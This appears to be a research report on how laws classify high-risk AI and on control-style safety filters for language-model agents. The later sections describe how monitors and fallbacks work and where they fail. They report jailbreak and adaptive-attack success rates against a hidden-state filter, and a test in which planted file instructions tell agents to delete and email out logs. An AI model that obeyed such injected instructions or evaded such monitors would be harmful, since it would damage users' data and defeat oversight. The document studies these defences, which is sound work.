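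A hospital system that recommends insulin doses would normally be high-risk under the first route, because EU law treats such software as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A system that decides which emergency calls get an ambulance first would be high-risk under the second.

Classification under Annex III depends on a system's *intended purpose*, which the provider (usually the developer) sets out in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish this from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside it. Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove the high-risk label, because it doesn't change what the system is for. This fits the view that the insulin recommendation remains safety-critical when a pharmacist checks it.

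For safety components, the company's description isn't always decisive. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

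Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. A failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide, even though the manufacturer may say that the software only saves fuel. The example predates the amendment, but the new wording leads to the same result. The failure test is closer to how engineers use "safety-critical" than anything in Annex III.

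### The exemption for minor tasks

A system with an Annex III purpose can still avoid the label if it does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment that comes later.

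The European Commission wants companies to read these conditions narrowly. Software that sorts scanned visa documents into fixed folders may qualify, but not if it also labels some of them "less useful", because the label could influence the visa officer. A tool may count as preparation if it shows a benefits officer the relevant law, but not if it recommends a decision in the case she is handling.

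The exemption never applies to *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's health, reliability or behaviour. A company also can't avoid the label by splitting a system into parts that seem harmless on their own. The draft guidelines treat linked components, including AI agents that work together, as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

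All four conditions depend on what part the system plays in a decision, not on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose document software in an asylum office wrongly marks a medical report as a duplicate. The officer skips it, rejects the claim, and the applicant goes back to a country where the police torture him. The software could be exempt, because the European Commission gives detecting exact duplicates as an example of a narrow procedural task. The Commission accepts that "certain risks might remain" in exempt systems, and says there is no separate assessment of whether the risk is significant.

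This makes the exemption easier to apply, because a company doesn't have to estimate the chance of a rare disaster. But a clerical error can be as irreparable as a bad judgement if nobody looks at the document again.

### Where severity and repair come in

The Commission must consider severity when it decides whether to add a use to Annex III, unlike a company classifying its own product. Under Article 7, it must consider how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they can opt out, whether a person can override the system, and any harm the use has already caused.

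Another criterion in Article 7 is how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. Outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights don't count as easily corrected or reversible, so a company can't argue that a harm is easily reversed because the patient can see another doctor. Read literally, however, this rule puts a sprained wrist and a lost hand in the same category, so the criterion does little to distinguish between the harms that matter most under the Act.

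The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it falls within one of the eight areas listed there and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already included. Companionship isn't one of those areas, so if chatbots that befriend lonely teenagers turned out to do widespread damage, the European Parliament and the Council would have to change the law to add them.

The Act also defines a *serious incident*, a term used for reporting harm that has already happened. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Only this last item has to be irreversible, so a patient who nearly dies of an overdose and then recovers has still suffered a serious incident. The system may have led to the harm "directly or indirectly",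 so the overdose counts even if a nurse gave the injection. The definition is much closer to Knight's broad idea of a safety-critical system than to IEEE's narrow one.

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum for the share of errors overseers must catch or the time they must have for each review. A hospital that gives its pharmacist 20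 seconds per prescription might claim to comply, though a regulator could reply that nobody can effectively check a dose that quickly.

### Later dates and unfinished guidance

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the law's preamble on EUR-Lex, the dates moved because of late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

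European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with later updates, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

Many existing systems may avoid the duties for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore still sell the same model in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. How many other systems avoid the requirements will depend largely on whether a routine update to the underlying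 language model counts as a significant change.

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called them a draft in November. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Federal agencies in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, but in April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. A use is *high-impact* if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect must be on something listed in the memorandum, such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health and safety, or critical infrastructure.

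The definition of high-impact AI applies whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal. They must also arrange human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm.

Suppose a veterans' hospital uses AI to recommend insulin doses. OMB presumes that AI for diagnosis or treatment is high-impact, but an agency can conclude in writing that a particular use doesn't meet the definition. The agency could argue that the AI's figure is only one of several factors the pharmacist considers. That would be true if she calculates each dose herself, but if she approves whatever appears on the screen, the AI's figure is the only real basis for the dose. So although human oversight formally makes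 no difference to whether a use is high-impact, an agency must know how people use the output to apply the "principal basis" test properly.

### When a clinician can check the reasoning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the human a much larger role. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA revised its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

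- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth condition, the FDA wants developers to explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how they validated it. A clinician making an urgent decision may not have time to review this explanation. A program that compares drugs for long-term high blood pressure could therefore qualify, but one that warns that a patient is about to go into septic shock would not, however well it explains the warning.

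This condition is a better account of human control than a rule that only requires a reviewer, because it covers the information and time the reviewer has. But it requires only that a clinician *could* check the advice. The developer doesn't have to measure how often clinicians notice a wrong recommendation, so a good explanation that nobody reads would satisfy the condition. The exclusion also has more serious consequences than a lower grade in the regulators' matrix for medical software, because a product that qualifies is not a device under US law.

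### Laws on companion chatbots

California and New York define the AI systems they regulate by their relationship with the user rather than by sector. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

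New York and California both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. New York also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they aren't talking to a person. California requires the same reminder for users the operator knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. From July 2027, operators in California must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on their crisis referrals.

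China adopted rules on human-like interaction services in 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 went further than either American law. Providers would have to watch for extreme emotions and dependence. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation and the provider would have to notify a guardian or emergency contact.

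Having a human take over addresses the worry that an automated referral is easy to ignore, but it would need a lot of staff. If staff spent ten minutes with each of the estimated 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week who show signs of suicidal planning, that would take 225,000 hours of work, or about 5,600 people working 40 hours a week. Contacting a relative could also endanger a user if that relative is causing her distress.

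Crisis protocols may also start too late, as they might have for Sewell Setzer. The Chinese draft's provisions on dependence might help detect such a case earlier, but they would require much closer monitoring of everyone else.

### The tests compared

The table shows what brings a system or conversation under each rule and, where relevant to the criterion, what the rule then requires.

| Rule | Severity | Repair | Human role | Likelihood |
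|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, classifying an Annex III system | Reflected in the list of uses; the company doesn't grade it | Not considered | A reviewer doesn't remove the label, but a minor task in a human decision can | Not estimated for each system |
| AI Act, adding a use to Annex III | Intensity of harm and number of people | Considered, but harm to health, safety or rights never counts as easy to reverse | Autonomy of the system and chance to override it | Extent of use and past harm |
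| OMB memorandum | Significant effect on rights, safety or services | Not part of the label; appeals follow from it | Oversight doesn't remove the label, but the output must be a principal basis | Not part of the label |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Not graded; urgent decisions don't qualify for the exclusion | Not considered | Central: a clinician must be able to review the basis | Not estimated |
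| California and New York | Focus on suicide and self-harm | Not considered | Referral to outside help | No threshold; the user's words trigger the protocol |
| China's 2025 draft | Threats to life, health and property | Not considered | A person takes over in a crisis | No threshold; the user's words or state trigger a response |

Whether harm can be repaired is the criterion these laws use least, although it is prominent in the UN's principles on business and human rights and in the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method. Legislators mostly account for likelihood when they choose which categories to regulate. Once they decide that hiring tools are risky enough, for example, the duties apply without a company having to show how often its own tool goes wrong.

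### A general chatbot used for something else

Suppose a woman with diabetes asks a general chatbot how much insulin to inject. Under EU medical-device law, as under the AI Act, classification depends on what the manufacturer intended the product for, so a chatbot sold as an all-purpose assistant normally isn't a medical device. Annex III of the AI Act doesn't list personal medical advice either. The hospital's system is high-risk even though a pharmacist checks its doses, but the chatbot can give the same answer to someone who has nobody to check it and still not be classed as high-risk.

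The draft guidelines close part of this gap. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use only in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. For example, a company that forbids customers to use its assistant for hiring but advertises it with a picture of ranked CVs would still have a high-risk system.

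Applied strictly, this could make many general chatbots high-risk, but only because of the uses Annex III lists. It would cover a manager who asks the chatbot to rank job applicants, but not the insulin question or a conversation in which a man comes to believe that the chatbot is sentient.

The Act can also shift responsibility to the customer. If a company gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk, Article 25 can make that company the provider, with all the provider's duties. The Act doesn't impose duties on people who use a chatbot for personal, non-professional purposes, and it shouldn't, because they are the people who need protecting.

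There are still good reasons to rely on intended purpose. A provider has to classify its system before selling it, when it knows what it designed and promised but not what users will type. Fines under the Act can be large, and it would be unfair to punish the maker of a recipe assistant because one customer asked it about insulin. A small firm might not launch at all if any unusual question could change its legal duties. Intended purpose also leaves a written record that a regulator can check against the company's advertising.

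A company's argument from fair notice is strongest at launch. A year later, its logs may show that thousands of people a week ask its recipe assistant about insulin. If so, it can no longer claim it had no warning. OpenAI has published its own estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it can hardly call such conversations unforeseeable.

The EU AI Act includes a test that considers foreseeable output as well as intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For providers, the ban covers systems intended to generate such material. It also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. Providers must account for foreseeable misuse and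 correct misuse that they observe or learn about from others.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions safeguards such as refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider that relied on contractual terms alone would probably struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

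Legislators could use the same structure for grave, irreparable harm in conversation. A provider would have extra duties if such harm was a foreseeable and reproducible result of using its chatbot, whatever the chatbot was for. This would be harder to apply than the image ban, because a regulator can see what an image shows, but a transcript rarely proves that the chatbot caused a death. The test would have to be based on the replies themselves, such as confident advice to take a dangerous insulin dose, because a regulator can reproduce those.

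A reasonable compromise is to classify a system by its intended purpose at launch and review that classification when a different pattern of use appears in the logs. The provider would get fair notice, and uses nobody planned for, such as the woman's questions about insulin, would still be considered.

### Do companies classify their systems consistently?

Predictability is a weaker argument for classifying AI systems by intended purpose if companies can't tell which class their systems fall into. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under the then-proposed AI Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. The other 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases involved employment, critical infrastructure or product safety.

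The same year, Marc Hauer and colleagues worked with computer scientists and lawyers to classify AI products and projects from a German public database under the Commission's original 2021 proposal. They estimated that the Act would regulate about 30% of them. They too found that it was often unclear whether a provision applied. The two results aren't directly comparable because the studies used different samples and different versions of the law.

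Neither study measured whether separate companies would reach different answers about the same system. If two companies agreed on all of appliedAI's clear cases and each tossed a coin for every unclear one, they would disagree on about 20% of the systems. Real companies may favour the answer that costs them less, which would make them more consistent but wrong in the same direction.

Later evidence from New York City suggests that this is a real concern. A city law requires employers to publish a bias audit if they use certain automated hiring tools, but it gives them considerable discretion to decide whether their tool is covered. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that investigators had checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Some of the other 373 may not have used such tools, but the investigators could not tell these employers from those that had decided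 in their own favor that their tools were not covered.

The EU's final text and draft guidelines give many more examples than appliedAI had in 2023, so classification may now be easier. Regulators could test this by giving 20 companies the same 50 system descriptions, once with the guidelines and once without, and counting how often the companies disagree each time.

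## What is control-style assurance, and what has it been shown to do?

A regulator who asks whether a chatbot's safeguards are adequate needs evidence about future conversations. Control-style assurance is evidence, of the kind used in control engineering, that limits enforced while a system runs will keep it out of the failure set under stated assumptions. For language models, this evidence consists of a theorem from 2024 and a number of later experiments, mostly in simulation or on test prompts.

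### How a safety filter handles one action

In Bajcsy and Fisac's version, a safety filter has three parts:

- The *fallback policy* is a way of acting that tries only to avoid failure and ignores the task.
- The *monitor* predicts whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after a proposed action.
- The *intervention scheme* lets the action through if the monitor approves it, and otherwise replaces it, for example with the fallback's action.

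The car in the earlier example is travelling at 30 metres per second and needs 75 metres to stop. Its fallback is full braking. At 120 metres from the queue, the driving software proposes holding its speed for another second. That would leave 90 metres, which is enough to stop in, so the filter allows it. A second later the software proposes the same thing. This time it would leave only 60 metres, too few to stop in, so the filter brakes instead, and the car stops 15 metres short of the queue.

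The filter intervenes only when it has to, because a car that always followed its fallback would never move. How often it intervenes depends on how good the fallback is. If the brakes could slow the car by only 3 metres per second squared, the car would need 150 metres to stop, and the filter would start blocking another second at full speed from 180 metres away instead of 105. For a chatbot, the proposed action is a draft reply, and the fallback might be a reply that warns the user and asks what they are about to do.

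### When refusing is dangerous

Most guardrails for language models have a monitor but no real fallback. Llama Guard, for example, is a model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and a developer can use it to block the unsafe text. Blocking works when the text itself is the danger, as with instructions for a bomb, but it works badly when the person is already in danger. Suppose a woman has just injected 50 units of insulin instead of 5 and asks a chatbot what to do. A guardrail that blocks all advice about insulin overdoses would stop the chatbot from telling her to take sugar and call an ambulance at once.

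Filters can also interrupt a robot in the middle of a physical task, and whether that is safe depends on what the robot is holding. *SayDo* (2026) tests whether models that refuse a hazardous task in chat will carry it out when they control a robot in a simulator. A provider's safety filter cut off at least one of Claude Fable 5.2's turns in 42 of 340 laboratory episodes.

The same benchmark gives a reason to filter actions as well as words. In one task, a model refused in every chat episode but lit the candle in every simulator episode. This is only one model on one task, but it shows that a refusal in chat can fail to predict what an agent will do.

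### The theorem and its proof

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if a system starts in a situation the monitor judges safe under the fallback, and the filter checks every action, the AI's internal state never enters the failure set. This holds for any AI model behind the filter and for any human behaviour within the operating assumptions.

The paper gives no proof of the theorem, but the argument is short. A situation is *recoverable* if having the fallback take over now would keep the system out of the failure set, whatever the person does within those assumptions.

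1. The starting situation is recoverable, because the monitor has checked it.
2. Suppose the situation is recoverable at some later moment, and the AI proposes an action. If the monitor approves, the next situation is also recoverable, because that is what the monitor checks. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback acts instead. The fallback could keep the system safe from here, so it can still do so after its own first move.
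3. Either way, the next situation is recoverable, and the same reasoning applies to the one after that.

A recoverable situation is never in the failure set, so the system stays out of it for good.

The proof does not depend on why the AI proposed an action. A filter that meets the theorem's conditions would therefore also contain a badly trained or malicious model, provided the model can't bypass the filter.

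### Where the premises can fail

The proof depends on the monitor having an accurate model of the world. Suppose rain has increased the car's stopping distance to 112.5 metres, but the monitor still uses 75. When the car is 120 metres from a queue, the monitor allows another second at full speed, which leaves the car 90 metres away and unable to stop in time. A chatbot's monitor would need to predict the user's actions just as accurately.

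The guarantee also depends on the person behaving as the designers assumed. If they assumed that a child will wait for the chatbot's answer before starting the microwave, the proof doesn't cover a child who presses start while the answer is still appearing. From that point, the filter can offer a guarantee again only if the new situation is recoverable.

Finally, the theorem covers only failures that the AI can infer, which leaves out any harm that the chatbot never detects.

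A conditional guarantee is still useful. If its premises are true, failure is impossible, so after an accident investigators know that at least one premise was false and can look for it.

Step 2 of the proof doesn't hold for the monitor that Bajcsy and Fisac propose for an ideal filter, because that monitor uses the version of their value function that averages over observations. A positive average doesn't mean that every possible next situation is recoverable, and it doesn't limit the probability of failure either.

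Suppose a shopping agent must not overdraw its user's account, and an action has an 80% chance of leaving the account $10 overdrawn and a 20% chance of leaving $50 in it. The average balance is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 50 = +$2, so the monitor approves the action even though it will probably overdraw the account. If the better outcome left less than $40, the monitor would reject the action, although the chance of an overdraft would still be 80%.

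Using the worst plausible observation instead would restore the proof, but if many observations are plausible, the filter could block almost everything. Alternatively, the monitor could calculate the probability of ever reaching the failure set. Averaging is then correct, because an average of probabilities is itself a probability, but the result limits the risk of failure rather than guaranteeing that failure can't happen.

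### A filter trained on consequences

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReGuard, a filter for language-model agents. ReGuard defines failure by outcomes in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget, rather than by whether a text looks harmful.

ReGuard is a small, one-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers trained by trial and error in a simulator. The model reads a text description of the situation and chooses an output, and the simulator measures how far the system then is from failure. The model learns to estimate, for each possible output, the smallest distance from failure the system will reach if it acts as safely as it can afterwards. The monitor rejects any output with a negative estimate, and the fallback is the output with the highest estimate. The monitor and the fallback come from the same training, which took 66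 to 150 hours on one graphics card, depending on the task.

To use standard training methods, the researchers had to give later outcomes less weight. When the only goal is to avoid failure, the learned score for an action is

*Q* = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ min(ℓ, *Q*′)

where ℓ is the safety margin after the action, *Q*′ is the score of the best next action, and γ is 0.99. Suppose the margin is +1 at every step until it becomes −1. A failure that is certain to happen in 70 steps then gets a score slightly above zero, so the monitor would count it as safe. This doesn't matter in a shopping task with five clicks, but it could in a conversation with hundreds of messages.

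#### Driving

In the driving test, a car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles, and the agent can steer left, right or straight ahead. The car can't brake, so refusing to act is never safe. The test therefore illustrates well why a filter needs a fallback, but real cars and most software agents can usually stop.

The researchers first let each guardrail steer the whole way. They compared ReGuard with an "ideal" filter that had the car's exact position, general models they hadn't trained for the task, and two "myopic" models trained to produce moves that scored well individually. One myopic model's moves were scored using the ideal filter's choices, and the other's were scored by a language model.

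| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal filter | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic, scored by the ideal filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic, scored by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

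The ideal filter probably failed mostly in runs that began too close to an obstacle to avoid it. ReGuard's failure rate was 5.6 percentage points higher, which is impressive for a small model that had only a text description. The general models are a weak comparison because they had no training for the task and GPT-5 had hardly any time to reason. Newer models may also do much better.

The monitor's errors matter more for the theorem. ReGuard approved 99% of the actions from which its fallback would recover, but it also approved 44% of those from which the fallback wouldn't recover, which it should have blocked. Step 2 of the proof allows no such errors. Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor overestimates what the fallback can do, and they offer no formal guarantee of safety.

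Some of the monitor figures for other models look odd. GPT-4o reportedly recognised 0% of the recoverable actions and 1% of the others. Reversing all its answers would produce a nearly perfect monitor, so something may be wrong with the question or the scoring.

The researchers then used ReGuard as a filter on Llama models of different sizes, without retraining it for each one. They compared it with a version of Llama Guard that they had trained to predict whether the next move would cause a crash. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every model. The Llama Guard version had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it detected danger, and no more cars reached the goal than without it.

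Adding a fallback to this classifier didn't help much, even when the fallback was the myopic model that had succeeded in 81.9% of runs on its own. The classifier flagged danger only when a crash was one move away, and by then it was often too late to avoid the crash. This result is the paper's best evidence that developers should train the monitor and the fallback together.

#### Shopping

The shopping agent starts with up to ten items in its cart and can remove at most five before checkout. The total must be no more than $50. Removing a cheap item lowers the total but can still make the budget impossible to meet, because the agent may not have enough removals left for the expensive items. Refusing to act doesn't help either, since the cart would stay over budget.

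The test used only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded with seven of them. Without any special training, GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, and three Llama models succeeded with four or five. A few lines of ordinary code that removed the most expensive items would have done at least as well. The result shows that the training method can work on a web page, but not that it is needed there.

#### Advising a driver

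The third test is closest to a conversation, because the AI can only give advice while another model, Llama 3.1 8B, steers. The test used two versions of this driver. One had no special instructions, and the other did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent.

| Adviser | Ordinary driver: safe / failed | Driver who heeds only urgent advice: safe / failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% / 54.7% | 26.4% / 67.8% |
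| ReGuard, when its monitor objects | 64.2% / 25.4% | 41.6% / 57.1% |
| Untrained Llama, at every step | 82.4% / 16.6% | 42.9% / 56.7% |
| ReGuard, at every step | 84.9% / 15.1% | 53.3% / 46.5% |

ReGuard more than halved the ordinary driver's failures while intervening at 62% of steps. However, the researchers gave it the correct steering choice, so the test measured only whether it could persuade the driver. The untrained model did almost as well with this driver when it gave advice at every step. Training helped more with the stubborn driver, but the researchers also told ReGuard in its prompt that this driver would listen only to urgent advice. Even with this help, nearly half of the stubborn driver's runs still failed.

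A real driver might also stop listening to an adviser that calls everything urgent. The simulated one had fixed instructions and couldn't lose patience.

#### What remains untested

The original theorem guarantees safety for every human behaviour within the operating assumptions. Pandya and colleagues leave the worst-case human out of their value function. They compute the best strategy for the AI and treat the person as part of the environment. Testing two fixed personalities doesn't show what would happen under the most dangerous behaviour the assumptions allow. To test that, researchers would need to train a simulated driver to look for such behaviour, as Bajcsy and Fisac proposed.

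The researchers give two further limitations. First, training needs a simulator that reliably reports outcomes, which many areas don't have. For example, nobody can confidently simulate how a lonely teenager will be after two months of conversation, although a shopping cart is easy to simulate. Second, the filter enforces one fixed definition of failure, whereas people's critical needs differ.

### Filters for words, tools and changing rules

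Some later work addresses the fixed definition. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates whether one filter for robots can enforce constraints stated in ordinary language. If so, a user could add a constraint without waiting for a developer to train another filter. The user would still have to think of the constraint, and the filter would have to interpret it correctly.

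Other constraints depend on the order of events, such as asking about allergies before recommending a meal. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) builds a monitor and a fallback for rules in a formal language that can express order and timing. It includes a proof that the filtered system will satisfy the rule, but a developer would first have to translate "don't let the user come to harm" into such a rule.

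For agents, *SafeMCP* (2026) predicts the state a tool call would lead to and classifies it as safe, critical or unsafe. It then removes the tools that could turn a critical state into an unsafe one. As in the braking example, the filter acts while the unsafe state can still be avoided, and it depends on the prediction being right.

Filters for text often use a *control barrier function*, which limits how quickly a system may approach danger. Let *b* be a safety score that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The score's rate of change must be at least −α*b*, where α is a positive constant. If α is 0.1, the score may fall by 1 per unit of time when it is 10, but by only 0.1 when it is 1. This limit tightens as the system nears the edge, which keeps the system from crossing it. If the score is already negative, it must rise.

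In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes before choosing each word or part of a word. They trained small networks to score the hidden states from harmful and harmless replies, then adjusted any state with a bad score by as little as the rule allowed.

The tests covered four open models with up to nine billion parameters. Without the filter, nine kinds of attack produced harmful replies in 6.1% to 51.2% of attempts, depending on the model. With the filter, the highest rate was 1.3%. An attack designed to adapt to defences was harder to stop. Its success rate fell from 72% to 1.6% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 70% to 53% on Gemma 2 9B.

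Qwen2 1.5B's score on school mathematics fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, although the paper describes the models' usefulness as preserved. With the strongest filter setting, the model refused 76.9% of harmless test prompts, up from 27.6% without the filter, and its general-knowledge score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to hidden states and depends on the networks having learned the right boundary, so it isn't a worst-case guarantee for the text. The networks learn from labels on the replies, so a reply that tells a child to take a bowl would probably count as harmless, whichever bowl the child then picks.

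A related method, NBF-LLM, applies a learned barrier to whole conversations and blocks turns that it predicts will lead to an unsafe state. According to *TRACE* (2026), NBF-LLM's developers trained it on four techniques for tricking a chatbot over several messages. It can therefore take account of how a conversation develops, but it protects against users who are trying to extract harmful material, and their conversations would look very different from those of somebody who is slowly losing touch with reality.

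### What can replace a proof?

Developers may be able to limit how often a learned filter fails, even if nobody can prove that it never does. The simplest approach is to establish a safety rate for each reply, but this guarantee weakens quickly as a conversation gets longer. If every reply has at least a 99% chance of being safe given what came before, the guaranteed minimum chance that 100 replies are all safe is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To get a better bound, *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups parts of conversations into "modes" and calculates separately how safe it is to stay in a mode or move to another. In tests on six models, measured safety was higher than the bound, as expected if the bound is valid.

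Another kind of guarantee concerns average safety. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) proves that its filter never reduces a model's expected safety, and that expected safety stays above a chosen minimum throughout a reply. If a safe reply scores 1 and an unsafe one 0, a minimum of 0.95 still allows one unsafe reply in 20. This guarantee is useful for a chatbot that might be rude, but it is a poor basis for insulin advice, where a single unsafe reply could cause serious harm.

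Bajcsy and Fisac, as well as Pandya and colleagues, suggest conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set a threshold. Suppose a developer has 99 simulated conversations that ended in harm, and records the lowest score the monitor gave in each while the fallback could still have helped. The developer sorts these scores from lowest to highest and makes the filter intervene whenever a score is at or below the 95th. If the next harmful conversation comes from the same population, the chance that the filter misses it is at most 5%. The method needs no assumptions about how the monitor works. But the 5% is an average over all harmful conversations, so the filter could miss every case in a small group of users. The 5% limit also stops being valid if the users or the model change in a way that alters the scores.

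The most complete recent example is a filter for agents in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026). An engineer describes each situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder and whether someone has confirmed the change. The filter then lists the types of action the agent may take in each situation, which always include stopping and handing over to a person.

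Logs of ordinary use show how often each action led to each result. Because the logs are limited, the method considers every set of probabilities that is reasonably consistent with them. For example, suppose there are 100 combinations of situation and action, and the logs contain 4,000 observations of an action with two possible results. At 95% confidence across all 100 combinations, the method allows for an error of about 3.2 percentage points, so an observed failure rate of 1% could mean a true rate of up to 4.2%. Four times as many observations would halve this margin of error.

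The method then works backwards from the end of the task. At each step it assumes the agent takes the most dangerous permitted action and the true probabilities are the worst ones consistent with the logs. The result is an upper limit on the chance of irreversible harm during the task. If the limit is too high, the method removes permitted actions until the limit is low enough. The limit applies to any agent behind the filter, so a company can replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

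The method doesn't need logs that contain accidents. If an action has never occurred in some situation, the method treats its result as completely uncertain and blocks the action if it could lead to harm. A simpler filter gave dangers that were missing from the logs a probability of zero and certified the system as perfectly safe. A hostile agent then caused harm every time.

Baheri and Wei tested their filter in a simulated file system with a scripted agent and six set-ups of small Qwen models. Some files contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the agents caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of runs. With it, they caused none in 1,050 runs, which supports an average harm rate below 0.29% at 95% confidence. One model completed 38.7% of its tasks with the filter, up from 3.3% without it, because a blocked action prompted it to go back and get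 the confirmation it had skipped. At one setting, the smallest model never completed a task and always stopped safely.

These results depend on several assumptions. Stopping must always be safe, which it often is for a file system but never is for the car without brakes. The yes-or-no facts must also capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei show how to allow for small violations of this second assumption. If the history can shift one percentage point of probability from one result to another, the limit rises by one percentage point per step. That is tolerable over ten steps, but after 100 steps the allowance alone reaches 100%, so the limit no longer rules out any failure rate.

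The method also excludes environments that respond differently depending on which agent is acting. The certificate can cover a file system's responses because it deletes a file the same way whoever gives the command. It can't cover people's replies in the same way, because people remember earlier conversations, trust some advisers more than others and may change their minds about them.

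## Which deployments need control-style assurance?

Building a safety filter and gathering evidence that it works take a lot of effort, and most software needs neither. Engineers therefore match the evidence they require to the harm a failure could cause. They might test a greenhouse thermostat in an afternoon and spend years analysing a reactor's shutdown system.

### How engineers match evidence to danger

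The US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), assigns each criticality index a minimum *level of rigour*, which is how deeply developers must analyse and test the software.

| Index | Example | Minimum work | Risk on record if developers skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software that alone controls a potentially fatal hazard | Analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
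| 2 | Software that informs a potentially fatal decision, with several independent safeguards | The same, without the code | Serious |
| 3 | Software that informs an operator, who needn't act to avoid a fatal accident | Analyse the requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Software that alone controls a hazard too minor to cost anyone a day's work | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | Software with no effect on safety | None | None |

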